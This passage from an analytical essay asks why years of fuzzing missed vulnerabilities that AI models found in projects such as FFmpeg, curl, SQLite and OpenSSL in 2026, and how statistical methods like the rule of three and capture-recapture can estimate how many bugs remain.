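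Companies could remove much of this doubt by choosing their targets and number of runs in advance and publishing the result for every target. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test came closest, because its totals cover every entry point the researchers tried, including the great majority where the models caused no crash.

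## What the surviving bugs have in common, and how many may remain

Even a complete search record would list only the bugs already found. To judge how many remain, it helps to know why years of testing missed the bugs now known, and how well a total can be estimated from an incomplete count.

### Why testing missed them

The bugs in the earlier cases escaped for four main reasons:

| Why testing missed the bug | Examples | Could a better fuzzer find it? |
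|---|---|---|
| No harness reached the code | SQLite's `generate_series`, ksmbd's Kerberos login, probably OpenSSL's CMS decryption | Yes, with a harness that reaches it |
| The line ran, but almost never with the harmful value | FFmpeg's slice 65,535, OpenBSD's impossible TCP range, Firefox's `rowspan` | Sometimes, if it also tracks the right value |
| Two threads had to act in a rare order | ksmbd's logoff bug | Only if it also controls the timing |
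| The program did the wrong thing without crashing | Most of curl's vulnerabilities in 2026, OpenSSL's unencrypted bytes | Only with a separate check for that behaviour |

A bug can belong in more than one row. SQLite's harness left out `generate_series`, and even when the Big Sleep team fuzzed a build that included it, the fuzzer still didn't generate the column number that triggers the bug.

Code that fuzzers haven't reached is the easiest gap to close. ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick, two related image-processing programs, had both been widely fuzzed and audited, and one fuzzing researcher thought the trivial bugs were gone. *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz began finding security problems within hours of each program joining, in December 2017 and February 2018. OSS-Fuzz eventually found more than 425 in the two programs, all with ordinary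 fuzzing.

GitHub's study of bugs that survive continuous fuzzing, which isn't about AI finds, found mainly the same gap. Besides GStreamer, it discusses the PDF library Poppler, which had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. But the fuzzers apparently got no feedback from the other libraries Poppler relies on, so they left much of that code untested. Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, had been in OSS-Fuzz for more than three years when researchers reported new vulnerabilities. People who fuzz media formats tend to concentrate on code that reads files and neglect code that writes them. Some projects in OSS-Fuzz fail to build, so the service doesn't test them, though their developers may believe it does.

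To help fuzzers find harmful values, GitHub proposes "value coverage". The tester adds artificial branches that sort a variable's values into ranges, so an input that reaches a new range counts as new coverage. In the five-line example from the start, the program crashed only when `padding` was 4312. If one range ran from 4,000 to 4,999, the fuzzer would keep the first input that landed there. A random value within that range has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 4312, compared with 1 in 4.3 billion before. Tracking every variable this way would produce far too many branches, so an expert has to choose a few important ones. The method might have led a fuzzer towards FFmpeg frames with more and more slices if someone had chosen to track the slice counter.

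In practice, fuzzers cannot reach some harmful values. The twelve-hour Poppler demonstration increments a 32-bit counter about 4.3 billion times until it returns to zero. GitHub knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for such bugs and recommends looking for them by static analysis, by symbolic reasoning about a program's possible values, or by having a person read the code. A language model that reads source code can also work out that a counter will overflow without incrementing it that many times.

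Guiding a fuzzer toward bugs that depend on timing is harder. GitHub suggests recording which code ran just before each branch, which helps if a bug depends on the order of steps within one thread. It wouldn't help much with ksmbd's logoff bug, which depends on what a second thread is doing. To find that bug, a fuzzer would have to control when each thread runs as well as what each client sends. SQLite's developers did something similar by hand when they wrote debugging code to reproduce the bug Tailscale had run into.

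A fuzzer can also catch wrong behaviour if the tester gives it a rule to check. For curl, one rule might be that a password meant for one server must never appear in data sent to another. A harness with two imitation servers could test this on millions of inputs. Thinking of the rules is difficult, and a program that supports dozens of protocols and options has a great many possible ones. GitHub's study is about crashes and hangs, so it provides little information about bugs of this kind.

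Many of the surviving bugs in code that fuzzers did reach depend on an assumption that holds in ordinary use but that the program doesn't enforce. For example, real videos have a handful of slices per frame, and real clients seldom log off on one connection while another is busy with the same session. Tests and sample files mostly imitate ordinary use, so they rarely break these assumptions.

FreeBSD's missing length check and OpenSSL's unchecked initialization vector were elementary mistakes that probably survived because nobody had looked or tested in the right place. These simple cases contradict Carlini and colleagues, who write that what is left in frequently audited code is "almost by definition" challenging to find.

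### What five million clean runs prove

The five million clean runs of FFmpeg's faulty line, an Anthropic figure that PiunikaWeb (2026) repeated, sound like strong evidence of safety. Statisticians have a shortcut for judging such a record, called the rule of three. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean runs, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

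3 / n

For five million runs, the limit is about 6 in 10 million.

Even that limit is probably too optimistic, because the executions were not independent. FFmpeg can execute the same line many times while decoding one file. If it executed the line 1,000 times per file, the five million executions came from only 5,000 files, and the limit on the share of files that fail would be 6 in 10,000. Fuzzers also make new inputs by altering old ones, so many of the files would have been very similar.

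A more serious limitation is that the rule covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. Perhaps only one in a trillion of a fuzzer's videos would have 65,536 slices in a frame, but someone who has read the code can construct such a video on the first attempt. An attacker needs only one harmful input, and clean runs can't show that none exists unless they cover every possible input.

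The record is better evidence about accidents, if the test files resemble the videos people play. Even then, a rate of 6 in 10 million matters for software as common as FFmpeg, because it would mean 600 failures among a billion videos.

### The cost of the next bug

A long clean record may also mean that a fuzzer has found nearly every bug it is likely to find. Google Project Zero suspected that AFL had reached such a "saturation point" on SQLite, where it had been very productive in 2015.

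Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured the diminishing returns from adding machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They then calculated the effect of adding machines by treating an hour on two machines as two hours on one. Twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time would require multiplying the number of machines again, for instance by two.

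This happens because some bugs are far easier to trigger at random than others. Suppose a fuzzer triggers one bug about once in a million inputs, another once in two million, another once in four million, and so on. Each time the number of inputs doubles, the fuzzer finds roughly one more bug.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs by fuzzing on 25,000 machines. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker using the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. Heavy fuzzing therefore gives defenders real protection against attackers who use the same fuzzer in the same way.

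It gives much less protection against a different tool. A bug that a fuzzer triggers once in a trillion inputs may be easy to find for a model that reads the code, and a new harness can expose easy bugs that the old one never reached. Most runs in the experiments also lasted only six hours, which is short compared with years of continuous fuzzing. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, the researchers removed the starting inputs because fuzzers that used them often stopped making progress almost at once. The result could plausibly extend to projects that Google has fuzzed for a decade, but that goes well beyond the data.

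### Sparse or dense

Researchers were arguing about how many vulnerabilities remain, and whether fixing them helps, long before language models could find any. At a workshop in 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, pointed out that announcing a vulnerability does harm as well as good, because attackers can use the announcement against people who haven't installed the fix. If the finder keeps quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker discovers the same flaw. Announcing it is therefore worthwhile only if

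p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_pub is the harm that follows an announcement, and C_priv is the extra harm from secret attacks before the announcement. For example, if C_pub is 100 and C_priv is 50, p must exceed two-thirds.

Rescorla tried to estimate p from public records of vulnerabilities up to 2003. If searchers were depleting the supply of vulnerabilities, they should have found fewer as a program aged, but he saw no significant decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Under the assumptions most favourable to depletion, searchers would find half of the vulnerabilities in about two and a half years. But the data were also consistent with no depletion, which would make p very small.

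Ozment (2005) disputed the idea that rediscovery is rare by documenting vulnerabilities that different people had found independently. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter then studied OpenBSD more carefully, tracing each vulnerability through the source code's history to find when it first appeared, because Rescorla's database often omitted older affected versions. Reports of vulnerabilities already present in May 1998 fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second. They tried seven statistical models, and the only one with an acceptable fit estimated that people had found 67.6% of those vulnerabilities, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

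The decline was statistically significant, but the researchers couldn't measure how hard people had searched. Fewer reports might mean fewer bugs, less interest or less skill. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so even a count of fixes may partly measure how many people were available. OpenBSD's TCP bug entered the code in 1998 and wasn't discovered until Mythos Preview found it in 2026, so it was present for nearly all of the study period, even as reports declined.

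A comparison with curl also shows how much a count depends on the search. Ozment and Schechter's 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities, old and new, amount to about 6.6 per million lines of code, while curl's 81 in 2026 amount to about 460 per million, or 70 times as many. curl's code is very unlikely to be 70 times as flawed as OpenBSD's was. Hundreds of people with AI tools were searching a small program, whereas OpenBSD's searchers had over 100 times as much code to cover and no such tools. The counting methods also differed, since Ozment and Schechter merged closely related flaws.

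In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (Schneier on Security, 2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier framed the wider question as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix makes software safer. If they are plentiful, two countries' hackers will mostly find different ones, so fixing those that one side knows about hardly slows the other. Dan Geer, a security researcher, expressed this as subtraction: taking one from six is a clear improvement, but "Six-thousand-take-away-one has no detectable value" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government*). Geer believed that vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the supply and have them all fixed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues instead that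 any modern software in use always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but unevenly distributed, with some much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) added that vulnerabilities can be sparse in a few intensively studied projects, such as OpenSSL and Chrome, while the world's software contains an enormous number and keeps gaining more.

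The findings of 2026 fit Schneier's view better than either extreme. A RAND study, cited in The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma*, had found that outsiders rediscovered only 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities within a year. By 2026, the Linux kernel's security list was receiving duplicate reports every day, and six people had reported the same OpenSSL bug. These people reported what they found, but attackers can run the same models. Rescorla's p is probably now high for a flaw that a widely available model finds easily. Fixing such a flaw is worthwhile even if thousands of flaws that are harder to find remain, as long as users install the fix promptly.

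### Estimating the total from duplicates

Duplicate bug reports are a nuisance to maintainers, but they also offer a way to estimate how many bugs there are. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrowed the method from biologists, who use it to count frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark them and release them, then later catch some more and see what share are marked.

Suppose that one team finds 40 bugs in a program and another independently finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40 bugs, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all the other bugs, its 30 bugs are 30% of the total, so the total is about 100:

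40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 different bugs, which leaves about 42 still to be found. Geer recommends a slightly corrected formula, which here gives a total of 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97.

The estimate assumes that every bug is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Suppose the program also has 200 timing bugs that neither team's tools can recognise. The teams would still report 40 and 30 bugs with 12 in common, and the formula would still give 100, although the true total would be 300. Differences in difficulty cause a smaller error of the same kind: if both teams mostly find the easy bugs, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low.

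This is a serious problem for AI searches, because many people use the same few models, often with similar prompts. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) made the general objection that, although little overlap can show that bugs are numerous, heavy overlap can't show that they are scarce, because the next tool may make hard bugs easy to find. The daily duplicate reports on the kernel list are therefore weak evidence that the kernel is running out of bugs.

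Comparing two teams' finds can also overestimate how many bugs remain. If one team searches only the network code and the other only the file formats, they will have no bugs in common, however few there are. Public records can also understate the overlap, because a bug usually gets no further reports once the developers have fixed it. If two teams would have found the same bug a month apart, the records may show only one report.

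Geer's column describes another method that doesn't need duplicates. Biologists remove the frogs they catch and then hunt again for the same length of time. If the second catch is much smaller, they have evidently removed a large part of the population. In the two halves of the OpenBSD study, people found 58 and then 28 old vulnerabilities. If they searched equally hard in both halves and all the bugs were equally easy to find, they found about 52% of the remaining bugs each time. The total would then be about 112, with 26 left at the end, somewhat fewer than Ozment and Schechter's model implies. The method doesn't work for curl, whose releases in June, September and October 2026 fixed 18, 9 and then 24 vulnerabilities. The maintainers had refused reports for a month before September, so the search effort wasn't constant.

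### A finite stock or another layer

In 2026, AI tools may have been using up a finite stock of bugs in these projects, as Holley argued for Firefox, or each better model may have been uncovering bugs that earlier ones couldn't find. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* takes the second view. It accepts that the number of bugs is finite but says that the search is nowhere near saturation and that each advance "exposes a new tail" of harder bugs. AISLE sells vulnerability discovery, so it would benefit if that were true.

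New code makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. Imagine a program that gains 20 new bugs each year and has 50 when a year's search begins. The usual tools find 40% of them, or 20, so the total stays at 50. Then a better tool arrives that finds 80% a year:

| Year | Bugs present | Share found | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tool | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| First year with it | 50 | 80% | 40 |
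| Second year | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Third year | 26 | 80% | 21 |
| Long run | 25 | 80% | 20 |

The better tool finds a burst of bugs, and then the yearly count returns to its old level, which is the rate at which developers add bugs. The program is safer, with half as many bugs as before, but the yearly count no longer reflects this. The count also doesn't measure bugs that neither tool can find.

SQLite comes closest to this pattern. Reports surged in the spring of 2026 and had apparently slowed by August. SQLite is also the smallest of the four main projects and among the most thoroughly tested, so its findable bugs should run out first. But the slowdown may have had other causes, and there is no good count of reports for the autumn.

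curl looked similar in May, when the Mythos scan added little to what earlier AI tools had found. Stenberg wrote that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find, but also that "We have not reached the end of this yet." The following releases proved him right. New code doesn't explain them well. Although curl's developers have on average written each line of the present code more than four times, many of the vulnerabilities reported in 2026 were years old.

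Better models may not have been needed. AISLE soon found bugs that the Mythos scan had missed, so perhaps the existing tools could have found many more if people had run them enough. Stenberg also saw only new instances of familiar kinds of mistake in the AI reports up to May.

The monthly number of fixes in Firefox fell between April and October but was still about ten times the 2025 rate, so many older bugs evidently remained. New code can't explain that rate unless developers had suddenly begun adding bugs about ten times as fast.

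A decline in the number of vulnerabilities found in a program does not necessarily mean that few remain. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied Firefox's vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020 and concluded that the browser was becoming more secure, although newer code was not necessarily better. That may have been true of the bugs that people could find with the tools of that decade, but language models found hundreds more several years later.

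The number of CVEs fixed per kernel release was still rising in August. But kernel developers add a great deal of new code, and the kernel's CVE policy is very broad, so we can't infer from the rise how many old bugs remain. The kernel has about 200 times as much code as SQLite, so even if its supply of old bugs is finite, nobody would expect it to run out as quickly as SQLite's.

The best evidence for another layer comes from tests that gave different models the same code. The older models Carlini tested found only a small fraction of the kernel bugs that Opus 4.6 found, and Mythos Preview caused about twice as many mild crashes as its predecessors in the OSS-Fuzz projects. However, the OSS-Fuzz test gave each model one attempt per entry point, so the older models might have caught up with more attempts. A fairer test would run an older model on one version of a program until it stopped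 finding new bugs, then run the newer model on the same version. If the newer model still found many old bugs, those bugs would form another layer.
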